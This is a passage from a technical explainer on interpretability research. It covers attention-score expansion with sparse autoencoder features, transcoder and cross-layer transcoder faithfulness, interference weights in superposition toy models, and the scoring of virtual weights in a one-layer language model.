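where A(q, p) is the share of attention that q gives to p. The bracket is fixed, but the attention depends on the text.

Ameisen and colleagues include these paths when they study a single prompt, using the attention recorded on that prompt, but this does not explain the attention itself. For example, when they asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, they could trace the answer "B" back to the "B" in the question, but not to anything that showed why Haiku chose that option.

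Kamath and colleagues address this by expanding the attention scores. They use sparse autoencoders to write the stream at each position as a sum of feature vectors, plus a constant and an error. If the features at the query position have activations aᵢ and vectors vᵢ, and those at the key position have activations bⱼ and vectors uⱼ, the score contains

Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢᵀ W_QK uⱼ).

This resembles the expansion of the two-layer model's scores into 169 terms, but with pairs of features instead of pairs of heads. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 terms, so the researchers look at the largest ones. On the multiple-choice question, they found that certain heads tend to attend to features for correct answers, and attend more strongly when the text calls for a multiple-choice answer.

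The method also revealed an unexpected way that Haiku checks whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attends from "yellow" to "banana" because the two fit together, and another group attends to "banana" from a colour that doesn't fit, such as red. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads alone changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers found no clear sign that Haiku recalled the colour of bananas and compared it with "yellow".

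The heads' weights also fit this description when analyzed without features. The eigenvalues of W_QK are mostly positive for the heads that detect a match and mostly negative for those that detect a mismatch. Elhage and colleagues had used the same test to recognize matching in the induction heads of a two-layer model.

The expansion explains attention scores, but not the attention that results after the softmax. Its features also come from sparse autoencoders rather than transcoders, so its links through MLP layers again depend on the input. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead splits the space shared by queries and keys into a few interpretable parts. Many researchers still freeze attention, as Barez and colleagues note of circuits built from cross-layer transcoders. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for training these transcoders,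 leaves explaining attention to future work.

### Telling similar features apart

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) used TWERA to predict what a feature does. It compared two features that respond to the word "green" and promote similar tokens. One feature's top-ranked connections by TWERA led to features for colour codes used in programming, and the other's led to features for naming colours. On a prompt asking for the colour of grass, suppressing the colour-naming feature changed the model's answer to "Red", while suppressing the colour-code feature had no effect. On a prompt asking for the code for green, suppressing the colour-code feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

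They then tested ten groups of three to five similar features. Claude Opus 4.7 had to pick the one feature in each group that would change a model's answer. A score of 0 means it always ranked the correct feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| Also the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Texts that activate it and its top connections by TWERA | 0.381 |
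| All three | 0.355 |

The connections improved the predictions, but the predictions were still poor. The test didn't compare TWERA with plain virtual weights or with shared activity alone, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the weights.

TWERA values also depend on the texts used to compute them. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem and proposes WeightLens, which describes features without a collection of texts. For each transcoder feature, WeightLens finds the tokens and earlier features whose direct weights are at least three standard deviations above the average. It adds the tokens that describe those earlier features to its list of candidates, runs the model on each candidate token, and keeps the ones that activate the feature.

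The last step removes tokens that seemed relevant only because of interference. WeightLens found a confirmed description for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. On Gemma-2-2B, the descriptions were about as good as those based on activating texts, and usually clearer. However, the features responded more often to things the descriptions didn't cover. The method works only for features that respond to particular tokens, and many features depend on context.

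### When a transcoder learns a different mechanism

All these weights belong to the transcoder, which could produce the right outputs differently from the model. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this with a network that outputs the absolute value of each of its inputs. The network needs two ReLU neurons for each input, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When trained on random inputs, a transcoder finds the same solution.

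Olah then made 5% of the training examples identical, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder learned an extra feature that responds to this example and outputs the answer. Using one feature instead of three lowers the penalty on activity, but the original network has no such feature. Near the repeated example, raising the first input should change only the first output, but the extra feature makes it change the first three. Virtual weights computed from this transcoder would therefore show connections that the network doesn't have.

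Olah almost eliminated the problem by also penalizing differences between the transcoder's gradients and the network's. In a real language model, exact agreement might not be desirable, because superposition probably adds small gradients that no feature should reproduce. Olah also points out that a separate transcoder for each layer can't differ much from the model, because it has to match the model's state after every step.

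### Skipped steps

Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom, because a feature in an early layer can supply part of the output of a much later layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that training encourages them to skip intermediate steps that the network actually performs. The researchers built a two-layer network whose first layer checks whether *a* differs from *b* and whether *c* differs from *d*, and whose second layer checks whether both are true. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but it used no features in the second layer. Its first-layer features detected combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly.

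The penalty on activity explains why. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues use, a feature's cost is

λ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ),

where c is a constant and ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of all the feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 at each of four layers has a total length of √4 = 2. Four separate features that write one such vector each have lengths that add up to 4. Writing to more layers is therefore cheaper than using more features, and it becomes almost free once the tanh levels off near one.

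The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while ordinary transcoders had similar numbers throughout. The researchers also studied how Gemma 2 2B recites a software licence. With ordinary transcoders, the prediction of the word "sell" involved a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing that feature made the model predict "selling" instead, and in a licence the researchers had made up, it shifted the predictions to forms such as "publishing" and "printing". They found no such feature in the cross-layer transcoder, whose circuit looked like pure memorization.

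Readers questioned whether the toy example matters, since a single layer can compute the same function. Georg Lange, one of the researchers, replied that the actual network uses two steps, so a one-step account of it is wrong. Another reader cared about such errors only if they lead to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing inputs other than the original 16. Lange liked the idea but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement than correct predictions, because two different methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every pair of numbers.

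Lange's distinction matters in practice even without new inputs. If someone erases the first layer's results before the second layer reads them, the real network can no longer compute the answer. The transcoder's circuit wrongly predicts no change, because its answer doesn't depend on those results.

The licence example is weaker evidence because, as one reader objected, the transcoder may have just missed one feature. Lange replied that the training penalty makes such omissions likely and that more examples were in preparation. Nobody knows the true mechanism in Gemma, so the ordinary transcoders could be wrong instead. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that in image models, each layer's reconstruction depends most on nearby layers, so cross-layer transcoders do not always rely on early layers.

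Ameisen and colleagues had already warned that their method can hide steps. In the Copenhagen example, ordinary transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other in turn, but the cross-layer transcoder left out this exchange. The researchers also disturbed the activations of the 18-layer model and compared its response with the cross-layer transcoder's. One layer later, the two changed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over later layers. Ordinary transcoders matched the direction of the model's response about equally well. The results therefore don't show that cross-layer transcoders are less faithful overall, though an average like this could easily miss a skipped step.

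The critics prefer to fix this by penalizing each layer's decoder vector separately, so that a feature writing to four layers incurs the same penalty as four features. One researcher who tried this on Qwen 3 models reported little change in how active features were distributed across layers.

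## A toy network that shows where misleading weights come from

Ameisen and colleagues could not confirm that the puzzling virtual weights in their 18-layer model were interference, because nobody knows which connections a language model should have. In a toy network, researchers choose the task, so they know the correct weights in advance.

### Five features in two dimensions

A two-dimensional space has room for only two perpendicular directions. If a network uses superposition to store five features there, their directions must overlap, and activity in one feature then looks like weak activity in another. Overlap is less of a problem in larger spaces, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Most features are also rarely active, so they seldom interfere with one another.

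Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of feature values x and then restore it:

h = Wx,

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Column i of W is the direction of feature i, and each entry of WᵀW is the dot product of two directions. To copy every feature without errors, WᵀW would have to be the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which is impossible when five features pass through two numbers.

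The network stored more features when they were active less often. When the features were always active, it stored only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When each was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and the others 144° apart. The cosines of these angles are 0.31 and −0.81, so if each direction has length one, WᵀW is:

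| | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 | From 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| To 2 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| To 3 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| To 4 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 |
| To 5 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |

The task needs only the five ones. The other 20 entries are interference, and half of them are nearly as large as the ones.

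The large negative entries often do no harm. When only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the ReLU turns the two values of −0.81 into zero, and the network outputs (1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31). A bias of −0.31 removes the two remaining errors but also lowers the correct value to 0.69. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) likewise treats positive overlaps as the harmful kind.

The network makes larger errors when two features are active. If features 1 and 3 both have a value of 1, the output without a bias is (0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0). The negative weights between the two reduce their outputs from 1 to 0.19, while feature 2, which is absent, receives 0.31 from each. With the bias, the network outputs only feature 2. But inputs with several active features are less common than inputs with one. If each feature is active 10% of the time, independently of the others, exactly one is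 active on 33% of inputs and two or more on only 8%.

A formula from Elhage and colleagues shows why the pentagon is worthwhile. For equally important features, inputs with a single active feature of value 1, and no bias, the error is

Σᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)², with the second sum over all i ≠ j.

Storing two features perfectly and ignoring the other three gives a loss of 3. The pentagon has a loss of about 0.95, all from the ten entries of 0.31. Without the ReLU, the negative entries would also count, and the pentagon's loss would be 7.5. No arrangement would then have a loss below 3, so a linear network gains nothing from superposition.

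### How overlap spreads from features to weights

We can also view the same network as a circuit with five connections, each copying one feature to itself. WᵀW is then a table of virtual weights, and the connections are in superposition along with the features.

Chris Olah worked out the general case in a short note that Anthropic published in May 2023. Let uⱼ be the direction of feature j in one layer and vᵢ the direction of feature i in the next. To store an ideal weight W*ₖₗ from feature l to feature k, one can add W*ₖₗ vₖuₗᵀ to the matrix W between the layers. The weight that a researcher then measures from feature j to feature i is

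vᵢᵀWuⱼ = Σ W*ₖₗ (vᵢ · vₖ)(uₗ · uⱼ), summed over all k and l.

Each ideal weight therefore leaks into other pairs of features, in proportion to the product of the overlaps at its two ends. Suppose both layers use the pentagon, and the only ideal weight is a 1 from feature 1 to feature 1. The measured weight from feature 3 to feature 3 is then (−0.81)·(−0.81) = 0.65, although the ideal weight for that pair is 0. Olah notes that leaks can be helpful. If the task also needed a positive weight from feature 3 to feature 3, this leak would contribute to it.

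The formula assumes that the stored weights add up, which Olah later came to doubt. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) give the example of two features that point in opposite directions along one dimension and must both be doubled. Under the formula, the first contributes 2·1·1 = 2 and the second 2·(−1)·(−1) = 2, for a total of 4, but a weight of 2 is enough to double both. They think that in some cases the combined weight may be closer to the largest contribution than to the sum. This matters for untangling the weights because compressed sensing, a technique for recovering a long list of mostly zeros from a shorter list of measurements, requires contributions that add.

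Researchers still disagree about how much superposition affects individual neurons in real networks. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in October 2026 that researchers had misread the field's early evidence. For example, a well-known InceptionV1 neuron that fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars may be detecting a V-shaped outline that both share. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in one language model have a single main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that this definition of a single function is too loose.

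Cleaner neurons would make the ends of a virtual weight easier to label, but they would not remove interference from the residual stream. GPT-2 small has about 50,000 tokens and a residual stream with only 768 dimensions, so its token directions must overlap however clean its neurons are. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* found harmful weights even on the direct path from input tokens to output tokens, which can be studied without extracting features first.

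### One hundred features in twenty dimensions

Olah and colleagues wanted to know whether superposition could explain patterns they had seen in the weights of a one-layer language model. They ask readers to have low confidence in all their claims and to treat the results like preliminary experiments a colleague describes for a few minutes at a lab meeting.

The first toy network has the same form as the pentagon example, but with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Each feature is active 2% of the time. Of the 10,000 entries in WᵀW, only the 100 on the diagonal are needed. If all 100 directions have length one, the squares of the other entries must average at least 0.04, so their typical size is at least 0.2.

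The researchers plotted a histogram of all the weights, coloured by how much removing each weight changes the network's loss. The colouring distinguishes the real weights from the interference. The histogram resembled one from the language model for a feature that responds to Hebrew text and the tokens that feature promotes.

They then trained a second network from a different random seed, which changes both the initial weights and the training examples, and plotted each weight against its counterpart in the first network. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the size of an interference weight in the first did not predict its size in the second. Josh Batson had earlier found a similar pattern in two language models.

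The pentagon shows why this happens. One network might arrange the features around the circle in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and another in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. Both arrangements work equally well, but the weight between features 1 and 2 is 0.31 in the first and −0.81 in the second. The weight from each feature to itself is 1 in both, because the task requires it.

Two networks trained from different seeds can also learn the same arrangement, and then their interference weights match too. A difference between seeds is therefore stronger evidence that a weight is interference than a match is evidence that it is real.

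The researchers had stopped training early because this matched the language model better. With full training, the real weights of the two networks agreed perfectly. The interference weights became more orderly but still did not agree. In other fully trained networks with equally important features, the researchers saw the pentagon's two angles when features were active 25% of the time. At 0.1%, they saw no clear geometric pattern, but the interference weights seemed to have an upper limit.

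### When a size threshold fails

In the network with 100 features, one could find the real weights by ignoring all the small weights. This did not work for every feature in the language model. For a feature that responds to base64, a way of writing binary data as text, some interference weights were as large as real ones.

To reproduce this overlap, Olah and colleagues replaced the copying task with a more complicated one:

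y = ReLU(Ax + v).

Here A is a fixed matrix of real weights, and every entry of v is −0.1. The network tries to reproduce y after squeezing 128 features through 16 dimensions:

h = W_down x,

y′ = ReLU(W_up h + b).

Its virtual weights are the entries of U = W_up W_down, which would ideally equal A. The features form eight blocks of 16, and real weights connect only features in the same block. About a tenth of the possible weights within each block are nonzero, with values between 0 and 1, so roughly 200 of the 16,384 virtual weights correspond to real ones. Each input feature is active 30% of the time.

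Some real weights are small, and superposition can shrink them further, while interference can make an unneeded weight large. Real and interference weights therefore overlap in size, so any threshold will misclassify some weights. For example, a threshold of 0.3 would discard a real weight of 0.2 and keep an interference weight of 0.4.

The researchers had trouble finding a task in which real and interference weights overlapped and two networks differed without settling into two sharply different arrangements. They achieved this only in networks that had not finished training, so the experiment shows that superposition can produce the overlap, but not that a fully trained network would have it.

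### Two definitions of interference

So far, "interference weight" has meant a weight that the task doesn't need. These weights are easy to recognize when researchers designed the task themselves. Olah and colleagues discuss two definitions that could also apply to ordinary models.

The first compares a weight with its ideal value, the one it would have without superposition:

observed weight = ideal weight + interference.

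A single weight can be partly real and partly interference. For example, if the ideal weight is 0.5 and the observed weight is 0.7, the interference is 0.2.

The second definition uses ΔL, the amount the loss rises when one removes the weight. In the researchers' tests, a weight is real if ΔL is above 0.0001. Otherwise it is interference, either because it makes no difference or because the network does better without it. This definition treats each weight as a whole, so all of the 0.7 weight would be real if removing it raised the loss enough.

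The effect of removing a weight is an average over inputs, and its sign can vary. An example is the weight of −0.81 from feature 1 to feature 4 in the pentagon, with no bias, when feature 1 and one other feature are active with a value of 1.

| Other active feature | Output 4 with the weight | Output 4 without it | Correct output | Effect of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
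| 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | Helps |
| 4 | 0.19 | 1 | 1 | Hurts |
| 5 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | Helps |

The weight helps in two cases by cancelling positive interference from another feature, but it reduces the squared error by only 0.10 in each. In the remaining case, its squared error is 0.65. If all four cases are equally common, the network does better without the weight, and it counts as interference under both definitions. If features 1 and 4 never occurred together, the weight would be useful and would count as real under the second definition, although its ideal value would still be zero.

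Features in real text are often related in such ways. In another experiment, Olah and colleagues used two sets of 100 features and activated two features at a time, both always from the same set. The weights between the sets varied more than those within them and included some very large negative ones. Positive overlap can even be useful between features that tend to occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes cases where each feature helps to reconstruct the others in proportion to what they have in common.

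Both definitions take too much computing to apply to large models. To find the ideal weights, researchers would have to build a model with an explicit weight for every pair of features and train it on a lot of data. With 30 million features, as in the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, there are about 900 trillion pairs, and Olah and colleagues worry that billions of features may eventually be necessary. With the extra capacity, training could also change the features or add connections that the original model never had. The second definition needs much less memory, but it requires a separate test of the loss for every weight. The researchers suggest testing a small number of weights in a real model and using the results to check methods that need less computing.

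### Cheaper estimates

Olah and colleagues compared four such methods in the toy network. They ranked the weights by size, by how often the two connected features are active together, and by Ameisen and colleagues' ERA and TWERA, which combine size with shared activity. For each ranking, they checked what share of the top weights were real and what share of all the real weights were among the top ones.

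They considered the second figure misleading because missing an important weight is much worse than missing a trivial one, so they replaced it with the total ΔL of the selected weights. The methods that take little compute looked much more promising by this measure, which means they found many of the most important weights.

In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on the 128-feature task. They could reliably reproduce the original patterns only by keeping W_down fixed during training. They compared the four measures with methods that run the network and use gradients to estimate each weight's importance. Their own method gives every weight a score. At each training step, it picks a random number of weights to keep, mostly turns off those with low scores, and adjusts the scores to reduce the loss.

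The gradient-based methods were far better than the four low-compute measures at finding real weights. Judged by total ΔL, they did nearly as well as ranking by ΔL itself. But they still require computing a score for every pair of features, so they don't solve the problem of size.

Arora and colleagues also object to removing weights one at a time, because this ignores how they interact. In the pentagon, suppose features 1, 2 and 3 are active with a value of 1. Output 4 receives −0.81 from each of the first two and 0.31 from the third, and the ReLU turns the total of −1.31 into zero. Removing either negative weight leaves the output at zero, so each looks useless on its own, but removing both raises the output to 0.31, which is an error.

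They therefore also tested whole sets of weights by keeping only the highest-ranked ones and measuring the loss. With some weights removed, the best version of their method reached a lower loss than the full network. This is possible because some interference weights increase the loss.

### Whether interference matters for safety

Olah and colleagues think interference may be the main obstacle to explaining a model through its weights rather than one prompt at a time. If researchers could safely ignore interference weights, they would need to understand only the real ones. Whether ignoring them is safe may depend on what the researchers want to prevent.

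Interference may be one cause of adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. In the pentagon network with a bias, an attacker can activate the output for feature 2 by activating features 1 and 3. A researcher who studied only the real weights would miss this weakness.

For alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended, the researchers think one can quite likely ignore interference weights, or at least that they matter much less than real ones. Nothing in training favors keeping a weight that doesn't reduce the loss, so a goal the model learned because it was useful in training should mostly depend on real weights. But the researchers are not fully convinced and say the claim needs serious scrutiny.

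One reason for doubt is that ΔL depends on the inputs used to measure it. If two features never occur together in training, the second definition counts the weight between them as interference, but that weight can still affect the output if an unusual input later activates both.

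## A one-layer language model with its virtual weights scored

Researchers who don't know a language model's correct weights can still remove a virtual weight and check whether the predictions get worse. Turner, Wu and Batson did this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, which Anthropic published around August 2026. They used a very small model because checking a single weight properly can take a billion tokens of text.

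### Six families of weights

The model has one attention layer with four heads, followed by an MLP layer with 1,024 neurons. The residual stream has 256 entries, the vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, and the model takes in up to 1,024 tokens at a time. The embedding and unembedding matrices contain 2·4,096·256 = 2,097,152 weights, the attention layer 4·256² = 262,144, and the MLP layer 2·256·1,024 = 524,288, for a total of 2,883,584. The model has no normalization, so the product of the matrices along a path describes that connection exactly unless the path crosses another nonlinear step.

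The researchers replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder that has 4,096 features, each of which outputs zero unless its input passes a threshold. They added the transcoder's errors back as a correction at each token, so the expanded model gives the same outputs as the original. None of their scores cover this correction.

Every path starts from one of 5,120 inputs, which are the 4,096 tokens and the 1,024 positions. In the table, W_E is the embedding matrix with an extra column for each position, and W_enc and W_dec are the transcoder's encoder and decoder matrices.

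| Family | Product | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to logits | W_U W_E | 5,120·4,096 = 20,971,520 |
| Inputs to features | W_enc W_E | 5,120·4,096 = 20,971,520 |
| Features to logits | W_U W_dec | 4,096·4,096 = 16,777,216 |
| Inputs through a head to logits | W_U W_OV W_E | 4·5,120·4,096 = 83,886,080 |
| Inputs through a head to features | W_enc W_OV W_E | 4·5,120·4,096 = 83,886,080 |
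| Inputs to attention scores | W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E | 4·5,120·5,120 = 104,857,600 |

The six families contain 331,350,016 weights, about 115 times as many as the original model. Training could not set them independently because they all pass through a stream of only 256 entries.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues give each virtual weight two scores. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, for better or worse. Its helpfulness is how much the loss rises, on average, when they remove it. A weight with negative helpfulness is harmful, since the model predicts better without it. They count ineffective and harmful weights as interference, following the loss-based definition from the work on toy networks.

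To estimate effectiveness, let a be the list of amounts that the weight contributes to each logit at one position, and p the list of output probabilities. The score is

effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)] = ½ E[aᵀFa], with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ,

where E is the average over the text and Var_p is the variance of the contributions when each token counts in proportion to its probability. F is called the Fisher information matrix, and it describes how sensitive the probabilities are to small changes in the logits. The score approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. A weight that raised all logits equally would score zero, which is correct because the softmax ignores such a change.

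For a weight w that affects a single logit, the formula becomes

effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p(1 − p)],

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability of the target token. Suppose the source is always active with s = 1. A weight of 2 to a token with a probability of 0.1% scores 0.002, while a weight of 0.5 to a token with a probability of 30% scores 0.026. The smaller weight is 13 times as effective, because the other token remains unlikely with or without the larger one.

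The calculation is more complicated for weights that lead to a feature, because of the feature's threshold. Suppose a feature needs an input of 1 to become active, the current input is 0.5, and a weight contributes −2 of that. A method that freezes the feature in its inactive state would assign this weight no effect. The researchers instead recompute the feature without the weight. Its input would then be 2.5, so the weight keeps the feature off. This method therefore detects a source that always silences its target, which TWERA misses. For weights in the attention scores, the effect depends on how much the information copied from one token differs from what the head copies on average, because moving attention between tokens that all contribute the same thing would change nothing.

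Helpfulness also has a simple formula when a weight leads directly to a logit. Removing the weight changes the loss at one position by

log(1 − p(1 − exp(−sw))), plus sw if the target token really comes next.

Suppose a weight adds 1 to the logit of a target token that has a probability of 20%. If a different token comes next, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.135. If the target token comes next, removing it raises the loss by 1 − 0.135 = 0.865. The weight therefore helps only if the target comes next more than 13.5% of the time.

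Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, and their average effect is usually close to zero, so it takes a lot of text to determine its sign. The researchers estimated effectiveness for all 331 million weights using about 537 million tokens. Helpfulness takes much more computing to measure for weights that don't lead directly to logits, so for those they measured it only for samples and for the weights in their worked examples.

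### The largest weight from "IN"

The training text includes some paper titles in capitals, with words such as "ACETYLCHOLINE", a neurotransmitter. At the end of "ACETYLCHOLIN", the current token is "IN", and the model correctly predicts "E".

Three paths contribute to this prediction, and none gives its largest contribution to "E". The direct path, which combines the current token and its position, contributes most to " Mrs". The attention path contributes most to "ely", and the MLP path to "ATION". But "E" gets a fairly large contribution from all three. If each path added 5 to its own top token, 4 to "E" and 1 to the top tokens of the other paths, "E" would total 12 and the others 7 each.

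The table from inputs to logits shows what "IN" contributes apart from its position. The largest weight from "IN" leads to "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. By the formula for helpfulness, raising the probability of a token that never comes next can only increase the loss. The harm is small because the other paths make "utions" very unlikely. For example, if a weight adds 3 to a token's logit and the token still has a probability of only 0.01%, removing the weight lowers the loss by about 0.0001. The pressure to remove the weight during training was therefore weak, and any change to the directions for "IN" or "utions" would have affected many other weights.

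The weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". The most effective weight goes to "T" and the second most effective to "E", and the rest of the top few also go to capital letters that could plausibly continue a word. "T" does follow "IN" more often than "E" does.

Both ends of this weight are tokens, so it is clearer evidence of interference in a trained language model than the unused weights between learned features in the 18-layer model.

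Across all the weights from "IN", size is only weakly related to effectiveness. The sizes roughly follow a bell curve, with a median about a third of the maximum. Effectiveness varies over ten orders of magnitude, with a median about a ten-thousandth of the maximum, but there is no clear gap between effective and ineffective weights.

### When the largest weights can be trusted

The largest weights are sometimes helpful. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights lead to the East Asian full stop and to bytes that begin Chinese characters, which the tokenizer can split into several bytes. Its most negative weights suppress tokens such as " European" and " fran". Ranking this feature's weights by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes the list.

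Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights connect it to tokens in Arabic script. These weights are ineffective and harmful. Ranking by effectiveness moves them down the list but doesn't remove all the harmful weights, since some are quite effective. A reader who looked only at the two features' largest weights couldn't tell which list was reliable.

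A third feature poses a problem because its inputs arrive along several paths. It fires strongly only on newlines, mostly in blocks of repeated declarations in languages such as Java and C#. Its largest positive weights in the table from inputs to features come from positions, which suggests that it detects certain places in the text. The newline token has only a small positive weight, far down the list.

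The positions also reach the feature through the attention heads, and the two contributions almost cancel. Turner and colleagues measured both in 271 texts. When one rose by 1, the other fell by 0.993 on average, and this relationship accounted for 91% of the variation. Their sum reached at most about 30% of the amount required for the feature to fire. Each set of weights is accurate, but reading either alone gives the wrong idea of what the feature does.

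Ranking by effectiveness puts the newline and other whitespace tokens near the top. The other whitespace tokens have strong negative weights. Attention brings in evidence of code from earlier tokens such as "public" and ");", in similar amounts whether the current token is a newline or other whitespace. The negative weights then stop the feature from firing on the other whitespace. Suppose the feature's threshold is 3 and attention contributes 5. A newline with a direct weight of 0.1 brings the total to 5.1, so the feature fires, while a space with a direct weight of −4 brings it to 1, so the feature stays off.

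### Removing ineffective weights

To see whether these examples are typical, the researchers measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from all six families, chosen to include many with extreme effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss, and those in the middle range were a mix of helpful and harmful. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in each family the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Ranking the weights by size did not consistently separate them this way.

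This pattern suggests removing the least effective weights first. The table shows how much the loss rises on text not used for training or scoring. The loss is in nats, units based on the natural logarithm, and a rise of 0.01 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1% less probability.

| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 nats |
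| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 nats |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 nats |

The full model has a loss of 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for assigning every token equal probability. Removing the smallest weights first gave far worse results at every level. The same was true within each family, except for the negative weights from features to logits.

Removing 99% of the weights leaves 3.3 million, close to the size of the original model, but seriously damages the predictions. The method also can't compress the original model. Each virtual weight is a product of matrices that it shares with many others, so removing a single virtual weight doesn't correspond to any edit of the original weights.

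### Why so many weights count as helpful

Fifty million weights are still too many for anyone to read. A better score might have allowed the researchers to remove more, so they used helpfulness itself to estimate how many weights are worth keeping. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, about 40% were harmful on average, and about 13% had no effect. Many of the averages were too close to zero for their sign to be certain. But even the clearly helpful weights made up tens of percent of the sample, or tens of millions of weights in the whole model.

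One reason the count is high is that, with a billion tokens per estimate, even a tiny benefit can be statistically significant. The model's whole advantage over random guessing is 8.32 − 3.38 = 4.94 nats. Divided equally among 331 million virtual weights, this is only 0.000000015 nats each, so a weight can contribute very little and still match the average.

The count falls sharply if one accepts a small loss of accuracy. The researchers added up the benefits of all the helpful weights in the sample and estimated that 2.43% of all weights, or about 8 million, would provide 90% of the total. That is nearly three times the size of the original model. Keeping 99% of the benefit would require 13.6%, or about 45 million. The 2.43% figure is less certain than it looks because it depends on about 190 sampled weights. Benefits measured one weight at a time also may not add up when millions of weights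 are removed together.

Turner and colleagues think the main obstacle is the basis, the set of units that the weights connect. Suppose a model has learned that tokens that end a word often precede tokens that begin one. If there are 1,000 tokens of each kind, expressing this rule between individual tokens takes a million weights. All of them could be helpful, and removing interference would not reduce their number. With one unit for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word", the same rule would need a single weight.

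This explanation is plausible, but the researchers have not yet found a basis that makes the model sparse. They suspect a better score would not help much in the present basis, because helpfulness, the most direct measure they have, also leaves tens of percent of the weights. They also say several of the transcoder's features still mix unrelated things, and the four attention heads probably do too.

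The model's loss was also still falling when training ended, after only 98 million tokens. In the toy networks, Olah and colleagues could reproduce the overlap in size between real and interference weights only when they stopped training early. Some of the harmful weights in this model might therefore shrink with more training. The researchers could check this by scoring the model at several stages of training.

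### Neurons or features as endpoints

Researchers could replace the transcoder in the basis with the MLP layer's 1,024 neurons, which would reduce the number of virtual weights from 331 million to 240 million. This would also remove the correction for the transcoder's errors and any risk that the transcoder works differently from the model. However, about 210 million of the weights connect tokens and positions to logits or to one another without involving the MLP layer, so a better description of that layer would not reduce their number.

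Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is the best-known recent argument for using neurons. The estimate that 90% of neurons have a single main function comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. About 7% more have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Positive and negative activations were counted separately in the audit, which matters for reading virtual weights. A weight of 2 from a neuron raises the target's input when the neuron's activation is positive and lowers it when the activation is negative. A neuron that activates in both directions therefore needs two labels, and the effect of each of its weights reverses from one label to the other.

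According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata also examined a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL and found one main meaning in about 70% of them. In 2023, while at OpenAI, Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons. The 1.7% and the 90% come from different models, though some reactions to the essay compared them directly. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz warns against this comparison in *I Can See Everything*.

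Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures arise as a neuron's function spreads from one thing to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another neuron responded to "pr", to some Base64 strings and to some Bengali text. The mixture looked arbitrary until Cammarata decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, and found words with "pr" in both.

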